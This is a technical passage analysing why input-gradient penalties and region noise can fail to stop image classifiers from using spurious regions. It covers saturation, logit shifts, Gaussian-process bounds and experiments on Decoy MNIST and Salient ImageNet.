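A unit or an output is *saturated* when it is on a nearly flat part of its function, so small input changes barely affect it. The clipped ramp has flat parts by design, but ordinary training can also produce saturation because sigmoid, tanh and softmax functions level off for large inputs. A saturated hidden unit passes almost no gradient back to its inputs, whichever output the penalty uses. If only the output probability is saturated, the penalty may still work, depending on which quantity it differentiates.

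### A hidden unit on a plateau

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the standard example from research on explanation methods. It compares the input $x=2$ with the baseline $x=0$ for a network with one ReLU unit, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at $x=2$ is therefore zero, even though $x$ is the only input and accounts for the whole change in output from the baseline. If $x$ were a feature in the spurious region, the region gradient penalty at $x=2$ would be zero, but replacing 2 with 0 would change the output by 1.

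*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a two-input version, equivalent to $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$. At $i_1 = i_2 = 1$, both gradients are zero. Setting either input alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input is enough to keep it there. One has to change both inputs to see that the network uses them.

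This kind of redundancy is also a problem for region randomization. Suppose $i_1$ and $i_2$ are two halves of a coloured patch and the mask covers only one of them. When an image contains the whole patch, replacing the masked half doesn't change the network's output, so training on that image doesn't discourage the network from using the patch. Replacing pixels one at a time fails in the same way, even with a perfect mask.

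Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Instead of a derivative, it uses the change in output divided by the change in input, which is ½ for the one-input example at $x=2$ with reference 0. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on the method, mentions the sigmoid and tanh gates of recurrent networks as units whose vanishing gradients DeepLIFT can handle.

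### When the penalty rewards dependence

With a smooth unit, saturation can reverse the effect of the gradient penalty. Let $f = \tanh(ws)$, where $s$ is the region feature of the toy example. The slope at $s=1$ is $w(1-\tanh^2 w)$. It grows with $w$ until $w \approx 0.77$, where $w\tanh w = \tfrac12$, and then shrinks towards zero.

| $w$ | slope at $s=1$ | squared slope | change in output when $s$ flips |
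| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.055 | 0.49 |
| 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 0.0009 | $8\times10^{-7}$ | 2.00 |

Above $w \approx 0.77$, the penalty falls as the model's dependence on the region rises. Gradient descent on the penalty alone would therefore increase a weight of 1 and decrease a weight of 0.5.

Adding the squared loss, with $y=s$ as before, gives the objective $(1-\tanh w)^2 + \lambda w^2(1-\tanh^2 w)^2$. At $\lambda = 1$ the objective falls steadily as $w$ grows from zero, so the penalty never stops the model from learning the shortcut. At $\lambda=10$ there is a local minimum at $w\approx0.09$, where the model hardly uses the region, and a local maximum near $w=0.7$, beyond which the objective falls towards zero.

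The starting point therefore matters at $\lambda = 10$. A network that begins with a small weight stays near 0.09, while one that has already learned the shortcut moves further into saturation. This is a reason to apply the penalty from the start of training instead of using it to repair a finished model. (The one-weight model has no core feature, so it can't show how strongly a better alternative would pull a network out of saturation.)

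Weight decay opposes this growth, but only weakly at common settings. With the usual settings of Ross and colleagues, $\lambda=1000$ and a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0001, it stops the growth when $w$ reaches about 5.3. At that value, flipping $s$ still changes the output by almost 2.

Adding small noise to the region has the same weakness here as with the clipped ramp. As $w$ grows, the tanh unit approaches a hard step at $s=0$. In this limit, its loss under noise is $4Q(1/\sigma)$, which stays below the loss of the best model that ignores the region until $\sigma$ reaches about 0.61.

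There is some evidence that gradient penalties do push units towards saturation. The digit networks of Rifai and colleagues had tanh hidden units and logistic outputs $F_i$. With one hidden layer, the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$ is

$$
F_i(1-F_i)\sum_l W^{(2)}_{il}\,W^{(1)}_{lj}\,\big(1-\tanh^2 a_l\big),
$$

where $a_l$ is the total input to hidden unit $l$ and the $W$'s are the weights of the two layers. Training can shrink this expression by reducing the weights or making their products cancel, but also by saturating the hidden units or the output.

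Rifai and colleagues plotted histograms of test-set activations for their best networks with and without the penalty. Activations in the penalized network clustered more in the saturated and linear regimes. The formula predicts the saturated cluster, but the linear cluster is unexpected because a tanh unit is steepest there. The penalty must have kept the contributions of units in the linear regime small in some other way.

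Saturation did no visible harm on ordinary test digits, and a unit that doesn't respond to small changes in a pen stroke may be useful. The histogram doesn't show whether units that respond to a shortcut would saturate.

### Which output the penalty differentiates

When the final probability is saturated but the hidden units are not, the logit still responds to the region. For a two-class classifier, let $p$ be the predicted probability of the correct class, and let $w$ be the slope of the corresponding logit with respect to one region feature. The table gives the size of four gradients that a penalty might use.

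| Differentiated quantity | formula | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.99$ | $p=0.999$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cross-entropy loss | $(1-p)w$ | $0.5w$ | $0.1w$ | $0.01w$ | $0.001w$ |
| probability | $p(1-p)w$ | $0.25w$ | $0.09w$ | $0.0099w$ | $0.001w$ |
| sum of log-probabilities | $(1-2p)w$ | 0 | $0.8w$ | $0.98w$ | $0.998w$ |
| logit | $w$ | $w$ | $w$ | $w$ | $w$ |

The penalty squares these values, so at $p=0.99$ a penalty on the loss gradient is 10,000 times smaller than a penalty on the logit gradient with the same $\lambda$. A network can reduce the loss and probability gradients by becoming more confident, even through the shortcut. If the logit is $ws$, the loss gradient at $s=1$ peaks at $w\approx1.28$ and the probability gradient at $w\approx1.54$. Beyond those values, increasing the weight on the region lowers both penalties, as in the tanh example. The other two gradients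 keep growing with $w$.

Several experiments in the previous sections, including the ImageNet tests with different activation functions, penalized the loss gradient. The comparison on Salient ImageNet in a later section does too. The fading matters less if a network never becomes very confident on its training data.

Ross and colleagues penalize the input gradient of the summed log-probabilities. This penalty keeps nearly its full strength for confident predictions but vanishes at $p=0.5$, where $\log p$ and $\log(1-p)$ change by equal and opposite amounts. That is the decision boundary, where the smallest change in the region can decide the class. If the slope with respect to the region is similar across inputs, the penalty still controls it through the other training examples. Moving predictions towards 0.5 also lowers the penalty, so it favours uncertainty, whereas a loss-gradient penalty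 favours confidence.

Ross and colleagues also tried penalizing the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability alone. For a correct prediction, this gradient has size $(1-p)w$, so it shrinks as confidence grows. They found the results comparable, with the sum over classes slightly more stable, and suggested that discontinuities near the decision boundary might explain the difference. Output saturation does not seem to have done much harm on their datasets, possibly because the penalty was already active early in training, before predictions became confident.

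With $K$ classes and logits $z_k$, the log-probability of class $k$ is $z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, so

$$
\nabla\log p_k = \nabla z_k - \sum_j p_j\nabla z_j ,
\qquad
\sum_{k}\nabla\log p_k = \sum_{k}(1-Kp_k)\,\nabla z_k .
$$

The sum vanishes when every class has probability $1/K$, which generalizes the gap at 0.5. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for a target distribution $t$ as $\sum_k(p_k-t_k)\nabla z_k$. Setting $t_k = 1/K$ and multiplying by $-K$ gives the sum above. In effect, Ross and colleagues penalize the gradient of the loss that the network would have if every label were uniform. Their penalty doesn't fade as predictions become confident, because a confident prediction doesn't match a uniform label.

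With more than two classes, the penalty can also be zero while the output still depends on the region, because gradients can cancel. When the network assigns probability 1 to class $c$, the sum becomes $-\sum_{k\neq c}\nabla(z_c - z_k)$, which adds up the gradients of the margins between class $c$ and every other class. With three classes, suppose the region raises the logit of class 2, lowers that of class 3 by the same amount, and leaves that of class 1 unchanged. At an example where class 1 has probability 1, the penalty is zero, but a large enough change in the region could still change the prediction to class 2. Squaring each class's gradient before summing would avoid the cancellation.

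Lerma and Lucas generally recommend that explanation methods use gradients taken after the softmax, except for methods whose gradients vanish near saturation. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient-based explanations differ significantly depending on whether the gradients are of logits or probabilities, and that gradients of logits locate the relevant part of the image better.

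### Noise on a confident classifier

Small-noise formulas for cross-entropy contain the factor $p(1-p)$, which also suggests that the treatment weakens as the network becomes confident. For noise of ordinary size, this weakening is often an artefact of the approximation.

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, analyse noise on the features of a logistic model, where the logit $z$ is linear in the input. If the noise changes the logit by $\delta$, with mean zero, it adds

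$$
R = \mathbb{E}\big[A(z+\delta)\big] - A(z), \qquad A(z) = \log(1+e^z),
$$

to the expected loss. The label doesn't appear in $R$, because it multiplies $\delta$ in the loss and $\delta$ averages to zero. A linear logit has no curvature, so the earlier small-noise formula reduces to $R \approx \tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta)$. As Wager and colleagues point out, this approximation encourages confident predictions as well as small weights.

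Now let the logit be $ws$ and add region noise with $\sigma=1$ at $s=1$. The logit is then $w$, and its noise also has standard deviation $w$. The last column shows the loss added by randomly replacing $s$, which is exactly $w/2$.

| $w$ | $p$ | second-order term | exact loss added by noise | loss added by random replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.098 | 0.094 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
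| 5 | 0.993 | 0.083 | 0.49 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.002 | 0.87 | 5.0 |

Once the classifier is confident, the second-order approximation falls as $w$ grows, while the true increase in loss from noise keeps rising. At $w=5$ the approximation is about 0.08 and the exact value is about 0.49. The noise makes the logit negative in 16% of draws, and on those draws the loss grows almost linearly with the size of the mistake. The second derivative at $z=5$ carries almost no information about that part of the curve. Replacement raises the loss even more, since half of the draws turn a confident correct prediction into an equally confident wrong one.

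This happens only if the noise is large enough to reach the decision boundary. With $w=5$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the exact added loss is 0.0009 and the approximation gives 0.0008, so small noise barely penalizes a confident shortcut.

As the output saturates, the noise penalty fades more slowly than a penalty on the loss gradient. The squared loss gradient is $(1-p)^2w^2$, while the second-order noise term is proportional to $p(1-p)w^2$. Ignoring the constant factor, the noise term is larger by a factor of $p/(1-p)$, which is 99 at $p=0.99$. For a linear logit, an explicit penalty can imitate small noise if it weights the squared logit gradient by $p(1-p)$.

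Adding more Taylor terms doesn't fix the approximation. At $w=5$ and $\sigma=1$, the fourth-order term raises the estimate from 0.08 to 0.58, and the sixth-order term raises it to 2.3. *On approximating dropout noise injection* (Schluter, 2019) argues that the series behind the quadratic dropout penalty diverges for logistic loss, and concludes that the penalty is an unsound basis for comparing dropout with standard regularizers. The paper states that the expansion converges only for changes in the logit smaller than $2\pi$. The limit actually depends on the logit $z$, because $\log(1+e^z)$ has its nearest singularities at $\pm i\pi$, which gives a radius of convergence of $\sqrt{z^2+\pi^2}$, or 5.9 at $z=5$. Gaussian noise exceeds any such limit on some draws, so the paper's objection to the full series still holds.

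The first term of a divergent series can still be accurate when the noise is small. Wager and colleagues compared the exact and approximate dropout penalties while training a classifier on newsgroup posts with 22,000 features. The two agreed through most of training and differed slightly as predictions became very confident. Training with the approximation gave results similar to those of real dropout. But dropout removes words independently, which usually leaves much of the evidence in place, so noise on a region that the whole prediction depends on is a harder test for the approximation.

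### Shifting every logit at once

The logit gradient doesn't fade with confidence, but penalizing it has a problem unrelated to saturation when there is more than one logit. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that one can therefore add any function $g(x)$ to every logit without changing the predictions, the loss or the loss gradients. This changes each logit gradient by $\nabla g(x)$, which can be anything.

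*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. After an alteration that left the output probabilities unchanged, heatmaps based on logits kept highlighting the upper left corner of the image, while heatmaps based on probabilities did not change.

A penalty on logit gradients can therefore be large for a network whose predictions ignore the region, if the region moves all the logits together. It can also be zero for a network that relies on the region completely. Take the toy example with one logit per class and penalize only the logit of the correct class. Let

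$$
z_+ = -w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-s), \qquad z_- = -w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s).
$$

The correct logit is $z_+$ at $s=+1$ and $z_-$ at $s=-1$, and each is flat at that point, so the penalty is zero at every training point for any $\lambda$. But the difference $z_+ - z_-$ equals $ws$ for every $s$, so the network makes the same predictions as a linear shortcut. Because cross-entropy depends only on this difference, even tiny region noise increases this network's loss as much as it increases the linear one's.

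Penalizing the gradients of all the logits closes this loophole. Shifting every logit by the same amount can then lower the total penalty only until the average gradient across classes is zero, and the remaining penalty measures differences between classes. Subtracting the average logit before taking gradients also closes the loophole, and it avoids penalizing shifts that don't affect predictions. A binary classifier with a single logit needs neither change, because that logit is already the log-odds of the two classes.

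The same problem affects measurements of dependence on the region. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that tests which delete pixels record changes in probabilities or accuracy rather than logits. But probabilities saturate, so a fall in the log-odds from 10 to 5 barely changes them. The change in log-odds between two classes doesn't saturate, and it isn't affected by adding the same amount to every logit.

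In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) tested a penalty on the gradient of a single class's logit. Their BlockMNIST images contain a digit and an irrelevant "null block" above or below it. They used integrated gradients to score how much the network's output depended on the null block, because saturation makes plain gradients unreliable. The penalty lowered this score only from 3.66 to 3.46, and accuracy fell from 99.1% to 94.6%. Yang and colleagues blame penalizing only one class's logit, which lets the network still respond to the block through the other classes.

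Their alternative, which penalizes the gradient of $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, lowered the score to 2.26, with an accuracy of 93.1%. Shifting the logits can lower this penalty too, because subtracting $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$ from every logit makes it zero for any classifier without changing the predictions. Yang and colleagues define the network's output as its logits, so part of the lower score could reflect such a shift.

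Accuracy doesn't have this ambiguity. In recognizing blond hair in portraits, accuracy on the worst group rose from 49.9% under ordinary training to 82.7% with the single-logit penalty and 85.6% with the alternative. Both penalties therefore changed the network's predictions, although a sufficiently flexible network could have satisfied either one without changing them. In distinguishing water birds from land birds, the single-logit penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 58.2%, and the alternative left it nearly unchanged at 63.8%. Both penalties covered the whole image, with no background mask.

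## Models that are flat at every training point and still use the region

The cubic and the clipped ramp have zero region gradient at both training values, yet their output changes completely when the region's content is replaced. A zero gradient can rule out dependence on the region only if it holds at enough region contents and those contents are connected to one another.

### Where the gradient has to be zero

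Fix the core features $c$ and let $S$ be a set of region contents. Suppose the region gradient is zero at every content in $S$, and a path of finite length inside $S$ joins any two of them. Then the output is the same throughout $S$, because the integral of the gradient along each path is zero. (The length must be finite because a continuously differentiable function can change value along a curve of infinite length on which its gradient is zero.) For a ReLU network, the output is constant on any connected open set of contents if the region gradient is zero wherever it exists there.

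In practice the gradient is small rather than zero. If its norm is at most $\delta$ along a path of length $L$, the output changes by at most $\delta L$. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) assumes such a limit for all region content within a distance $\epsilon$ of the training content and derives the bound $\delta\epsilon(1+\tfrac12\epsilon)$. The factor in brackets is unnecessary, since the path integral gives $\delta\epsilon$. It comes from a false claim that a small gradient throughout a neighbourhood keeps the Hessian equally small. For example, the slope of $0.01\sin(100s)$ never exceeds 1, but its second derivative reaches 100.

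If $S$ consists of isolated contents, zero gradients give no information about whether the model depends on the region. For any finite list of contents and any outputs assigned to them, some smooth function produces those outputs and is flat around each content. Because a training set is finite, a sufficiently flexible model can satisfy the penalty exactly and still use the region in any way. This generalizes the warning by Rifai and colleagues about infinitesimal moves. They suggested making the distance over which the model stays flat an adjustable setting.

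Ruling out dependence with isolated contents also requires a limit on how fast the slope can change. Suppose the slope is zero at two contents a distance $d$ apart and changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. The slope can then reach at most $Md/2$, halfway between them, and the outputs at the two ends can differ by at most $Md^2/4$. In the two-feature toy example, a full shortcut must rise by 2 over a distance of 2, which requires $M \ge 2$. Three more flat training contents, at $-\tfrac12$, 0 and $\tfrac12$, would raise the requirement to $M \ge 8$, because the output would have to level off and start rising again at each of them.

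A patch that is either present or absent is therefore a bad case for the gradient penalty. The region contains either plain skin or a coloured patch, with a wide gap between the two groups, and a model can be flat within each group and change only in the gap. The masks on plain-skin images are empty, so only the weaker one-ended bound of $Md^2/2$ applies. A region that shows one of a few fixed colours also has gaps, but a background photographed in many kinds of light has smaller ones.

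Even densely spread contents don't quite meet the condition, because the condition holds the core features fixed, while each training image pairs one content with one set of core features. Suppose the model is flat at a red patch beside one lesion and at an orange patch beside another. This flatness limits the effect of changing red to orange beside the first lesion only if the model responds to patches similarly beside both lesions. Networks may well respond similarly, since the same units process every image, but the penalty doesn't require it.

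Networks built from tanh, sigmoid or GELU units are analytic functions, so if their region gradient is exactly zero on any open set of inputs, however small, it is zero everywhere. A gradient that is only nearly zero on such a set need not be small elsewhere, and the GELU version of the clipped ramp is an example.

### A Gaussian process with zero-derivative observations

Heo and colleagues analyse the role of smoothness with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that is updated on data. Their model has two inputs, a core feature $x_1$ and a shortcut $x_2$. Before any data, the function's values at inputs $x$ and $\tilde x$ have covariance

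$$
k(x,\tilde x) = \exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{2}\frac{(x_i-\tilde x_i)^2}{\theta_i^2}\Big).
$$

The length scale $\theta_i$ is roughly the distance over which the function changes appreciably along input $i$. Each $\theta_i^{-2}$ has a Gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and mean $\alpha/\beta$, so a larger $\alpha/\beta$ favours rougher functions.

Heo and colleagues represent the gradient penalty by adding an observation that $\partial f/\partial x_2 = 0$ at each training point, which corresponds to an infinitely strong penalty. Differentiation is linear, so function values and derivatives remain jointly Gaussian, and the updated mean function has a closed form for given length scales.

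Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the change in the function when the shortcut moves by $\delta$:

$$
f(x_1,x_2+\delta) - f(x_1,x_2) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),
$$

where $\Theta$ means "of the order of". They conclude that the penalty makes a model ignore the shortcut globally only if $\alpha/\beta$ is very small, which means that the whole family of functions must be very smooth.

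The bound can't hold as a positive lower bound for all data. Reversing the sign of every label reverses the sign of the fitted function and therefore of the change, so the change and its negative would both have to be positive. The proof in the appendix multiplies inequalities by coefficients that depend on the labels, which is invalid when a coefficient is negative. It also treats these coefficients as constants when averaging over the length scales, although they come from inverting a matrix that depends on the length scales.

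The proof also assumes that $\delta$ is much smaller than the distance from $x_2$ to every training point. This excludes any move that starts at a training image, where the penalty acts, and any replacement of one training content with another.

The conclusion about smoothness still holds in a case small enough to solve exactly. The two training points are $(1,1)$ with label 1 and $(-1,-1)$ with label $-1$, so each feature predicts the label perfectly, and both features have the same fixed length scale $\theta$. The table shows how much the mean function changes when $x_2$ flips from 1 to $-1$ while $x_1$ stays at 1.

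| length scale $\theta$ | labels only | labels and zero derivatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Given only the labels, the function relies equally on the two features at every length scale. At short length scales, adding the zero derivatives makes almost no difference, because the function flattens at the training points and changes between them. At long length scales, adding them removes nearly all of the dependence. The remaining dependence is close to $2/\theta^2$, which agrees with the theorem's claim that the change is proportional to the typical size of $\theta^{-2}$.

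Heo and colleagues concede that using a different prior for each input would remove the problem. In the two-point example, length scales of 1 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$ reduce the change to 0.03 without any derivative observations. But they argue that deep networks have no separate smoothness parameter for each input, so in practice one can only smooth the whole model. That is a fair argument for a patch that appears in a different place in every image, but it is less convincing when the region always occupies the same inputs, like a column in a table of patient records, because one can then apply extra weight decay to the first-layer weights of those inputs.

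### The bound for robust training

Theorem 2 concerns robust training, which fits the label at altered region contents as well as the original one. Heo and colleagues call an input covered if the loss there is below a small threshold. They define the coverage $C$ as the largest distance, measured along $x_2$, from any input to the nearest covered input, so a smaller $C$ means better coverage. The theorem states that

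$$
|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)| \;\le\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max},
$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest displacement of $x_2$ and $f_{\max}$ the largest function value. The factor $\alpha/\beta$ appears here too, but robust training can make the bound small by reducing $C$, without making the functions smoother.

As printed, the definition of $C$ uses only the second coordinates, so an input counts as close to a covered one even if their core features differ. In the toy example, where $s$ takes only two values, ordinary training already achieves $C=0$ under this definition with a model that depends entirely on $s$. The proof uses pairs of inputs that share core features, and the definition needs the same restriction.

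The proof also bounds the function's slope by $\delta_{\max}f_{\max}/\theta^2$, which is wrong for smooth functions. Suppose two training points have the same core feature, with labels $-1$ and $+1$ at $x_2=-1$ and $x_2=+1$. A function that fits both must have an average slope of 1 between them at any length scale, but at $\theta=10$ the proof's bound is at most 0.02.

A sound version of the argument doesn't need a Gaussian process. Suppose the slope of the model's output with respect to the region never exceeds $L$. Suppose also that, for any given core features, every possible content of the region lies within a distance $C$ of a content at which the model outputs the correct label. Then, for those core features, every output is within $LC$ of the label, and any two outputs differ by at most $2LC$. If the model fits the labels only approximately at the nearby contents, its fitting errors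 add to these bounds.

Fitting labels at altered contents has the advantage of returning the output to the label at every covered content, so changes can't build up from one gap to the next. The gradient penalty constrains only the slope at each content, so the output can climb a little further in every gap.

An appendix extends the criticism of the gradient penalty to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. It states that if a network has zero region gradient at all training points, its output still changes by an amount of order $(\lVert v\rVert^2+\lVert W\rVert_F^2)\lVert\Delta x\rVert$ when the region moves by $\Delta x$, where $v$ and $W$ are the output and input weights. But the proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so it shows only that the change is at most this large. For example, a network that ignores the region has zero region gradient, and its output doesn't change at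 all when the region moves, however large its other weights are.

Any network of this form changes by at most half of that expression, whether or not training penalizes the gradient. Small weights therefore guarantee that the network depends little on the region, but they also limit how strongly it can respond to the core features.

### How weight decay helps the penalty

Heo and colleagues also trained a three-layer network on a small two-dimensional data set in which the second coordinate is a shortcut. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the decision boundary was nearly vertical near every training point, as it should be, but it curved between them, so changing only the second coordinate could change the predicted class. With a weight-decay coefficient of 1, the boundary became nearly straight. A robust training method produced nearly vertical boundaries without weight decay.

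This example shows that ordinary gradient-based training can reach a model that is locally flat and still uses the shortcut. However, it covers only one small data set, and Heo and colleagues plot the boundaries without measuring how much the outputs changed.

A calculation with the clipped ramp shows why weight decay helps. Suppose a network has one hidden layer, each hidden unit takes either $c$ or $s$ as input, and the training loss is the squared loss plus $\mu$ times the sum of the squared weights, excluding biases. A ReLU unit that contributes a slope of $k$ then adds at least $2\mu k$ to the loss. A linear shortcut needs one such unit, as does a linear response to the core feature if its values are bounded. The widest ramp that is flat at both training values needs two units with the same slope as the linear shortcut, so its minimum weight penalty is twice as large for the same change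 in output.

The table gives the models that minimize the total loss, with a very large $\lambda$ where the gradient penalty applies.

| weight decay $\mu$ | change when $s$ flips, weight decay only | change when $s$ flips, both penalties | weight on core, both penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.17 | 1.66 | 0 | 0.66 |
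| 0.30 | 1.40 | 0 | 0.56 |

Weight decay alone shrinks the shortcut slightly but never makes the model use the core feature. The two features cost the same for a given slope, and the shortcut is more accurate. The gradient penalty alone leaves the ramp untouched. When training uses both, the gradient penalty rules out the linear shortcut and weight decay makes the ramp more expensive than the core feature, so the model switches over as $\mu$ rises. (Units that read both features would change the numbers.)

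When the shortcut disappears, the weight on the core feature is only about 0.67, below the best value of 0.8, and more weight decay lowers it further. Heo and colleagues call this over-smoothing. Ghitu and colleagues make the same criticism. They say a small parameter norm keeps gradients more stable when the content changes, but weight decay doesn't distinguish the region from the core features and hampers learning from both.

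The gradient penalty can also smooth the whole model, even without strong weight decay. Heo and colleagues observed that one way to reduce gradients on the region is to reduce them everywhere, which may make the network insensitive to the core features.

### Whether training reaches such models

Decoy MNIST is good evidence that training often avoids these solutions. Ross and colleagues set the shade of the swatch to $255-25y$ for digit $y$, so the training images contain ten isolated shades, from 255 for a zero down to 30 for a nine. Their network could in principle have learned a staircase, flat at each of the ten shades and rising between them, which would have escaped the gradient penalty. Such a model would have failed on the test images, where the shade is random. Instead, test accuracy with the penalty matched the 96% baseline for ordinary digits. (Ross and colleagues report the match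 without an exact figure.)

The network had two hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU units, which was enough to represent a staircase. Each of the nine rises needs two units, and these units can take input from all four corners at once because the corners without a swatch are normally black. Several features of the experiment may explain why training didn't produce a staircase.

On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring shades differ by about 0.1, so the output needs about 100 times as much curvature to rise by a given amount between two of them as it does between two contents that are 1 apart. The staircase also needs more units and steeper slopes. If its flat parts take up half of each gap, it needs 18 units with twice the slope of a straight line, which needs only one unit. The weight decay penalty on these two layers would then be about 36 times as large as for the line, leaving biases aside. Ross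 and colleagues used weight decay throughout and didn't report results without it, so their experiment doesn't show how much weight decay contributed.

The variety in the other inputs probably helped too. Each shade appeared in all four corners and beside many differently drawn digits, so a staircase would have had to stay flat across all these combinations. The network also had the digits as a good alternative to the swatches. Ross and colleagues point out that the swatch rule is not especially simple and the digits are not especially complex, which is partly why even the unpenalized network did better than guessing.

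A later repetition was less successful. Ghitu and colleagues found that the penalty raised average accuracy on Decoy MNIST from 63.9% to 92.2%, but accuracy on the worst-performing group of test images was only 85.4%. The best method in their comparison averaged 97.0%, so the penalized model probably still depended somewhat on the swatch. On a harder version by Heo and colleagues, in which a decoy fills half of each image, the penalty alone recovered much less of the lost accuracy.

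The skin images have few of the properties that may have helped the gradient penalty on Decoy MNIST. They fall into two widely separated groups, those with a patch and those without. The masks are empty in the second group, and the lesion is harder to learn than the patch. The penalty's success on Decoy MNIST, where the region takes ten closely spaced shades, is therefore weak evidence that it would work on the skin images.

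Ross and colleagues also tested removing the whole region on tabular data. They joined four flower measurements from the Iris data set to 30 measurements from a breast-cancer data set, so that both parts predicted the label. Without the penalty, average test accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test set. After training with a penalty on those four features, accuracy was almost the same with and without them. Because removal is a finite change, this is direct evidence that the penalized model depended little on the flower measurements, although the data set had only 100 examples.

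Ross and colleagues' experiment with artificial colour images is harder to interpret. Each image was 5×5 pixels in four possible colours, and two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row, both predicted the label perfectly. Networks normally learned the corner rule. When gradients on the corners were penalized, the largest gradients at 1,000 test images moved to the top row. Masks on as few as 50 training images were enough if every batch included some of them, so flatness carried over to images without a mask. But both rules also held in the test set, so we can't tell from accuracy whether the network still used the corners. A network could still use them and have the same gradients if its output was flat at each of the four colours but changed between them.

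A further run gives some evidence against this possibility. A network that had found a flat way to use either rule would have stayed accurate when input gradients were penalized on both sets of pixels, but when Ross and colleagues did this, accuracy fell to chance. They caution that the penalty was so strong ($\lambda=10^6$) that the accuracy may be misleading.

Low gradients are a poor substitute for a replacement test. *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) describes findings that retraining can suppress a feature's reported importance while leaving the model's predictions almost unchanged, in some cases because the model has switched to correlated features.

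## Experiments that apply noise and gradient penalties to the same masks

A fair comparison between adding noise to a region and penalizing its input gradients needs the same network, the same masks and a known shortcut. Rifai and colleagues compared noise with the penalty on whole images with no shortcut, and Ross and colleagues tested only the penalty. Two later groups applied both methods to the same masks. In both comparisons, the best results mostly came from combining the penalty with some perturbation of the region.

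### Backgrounds in ImageNet

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* makes the larger comparison, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi took an adversarially trained network and found the five neurons that best predicted each class. Crowd workers judged whether each neuron responded to the object (core) or to something around it, and rated 4,370 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs as core. The parts of an image that activate the core neurons form a soft core mask, with values between 0 and 1.

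The region in this experiment is everything outside the core mask, so it includes harmless background as well as shortcuts. One treatment adds Gaussian noise to the region, and the other penalizes the squared gradient of the cross-entropy loss there. Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 four times with each treatment, for 15 epochs without data augmentation.

| Treatment | clean accuracy | core accuracy | spurious accuracy |
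| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 74.4% ± 0.7 | 52.0% ± 2.0 | 12.1% ± 1.8 |
| region noise | 73.7% ± 0.7 | 59.2% ± 6.4 | 11.5% ± 5.7 |
| gradient penalty | 75.1% ± 0.1 | 54.4% ± 1.7 | 12.4% ± 2.4 |
| both | 75.0% ± 0.2 | 63.9% ± 2.9 | 9.0% ± 3.0 |

Core accuracy is accuracy on test images with Gaussian noise ($\sigma=0.25$) added outside the core, and spurious accuracy is accuracy with the same noise added to the core. A network that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

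If the error bars are standard deviations over the four trials, combining noise with the penalty improves core accuracy over ordinary training by nearly seven standard errors. Noise alone beats the penalty alone by 4.9 points, or about 1.5 standard errors, and the combination beats noise alone by 4.6 points, or about 1.3. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the combination improves on ordinary training, but only weak evidence for how noise, the penalty and the combination rank against each other.

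The measure also favours noise training, because core accuracy tests the network on the same kind of corruption used in training. A network can learn to ignore pixel noise and still recognize the background behind it. Independent noise with $\sigma=0.25$ shifts the average colour of a 20×20 block of pixels by only about 0.0125, so large shapes and colours remain visible.

Measurements of pretrained networks in the same paper confirm that this noise leaves much of the content readable. ConViT-B, an image transformer, was 94.8% accurate on clean images, 93.8% with noise outside the core and 91.1% with noise on the core. Both the object and the background probably remained visible to the network under the noise, because if the noise had destroyed the content it covered, these figures would mean that the network needed neither.

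Singla and colleagues try to correct for this with relative core sensitivity (RCS), which divides the gap between core and spurious accuracy by the largest gap possible for the same average of the two. The score rises from 0.62 without treatment to 0.63 with the penalty, 0.69 with noise and 0.76 with both. RCS corrects for tolerance to noise everywhere in the image, but not for tolerance learned only outside the core, which this noise treatment teaches.

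The penalty may also have been weaker than necessary, because it acts on the loss gradient, which shrinks as predictions become confident.

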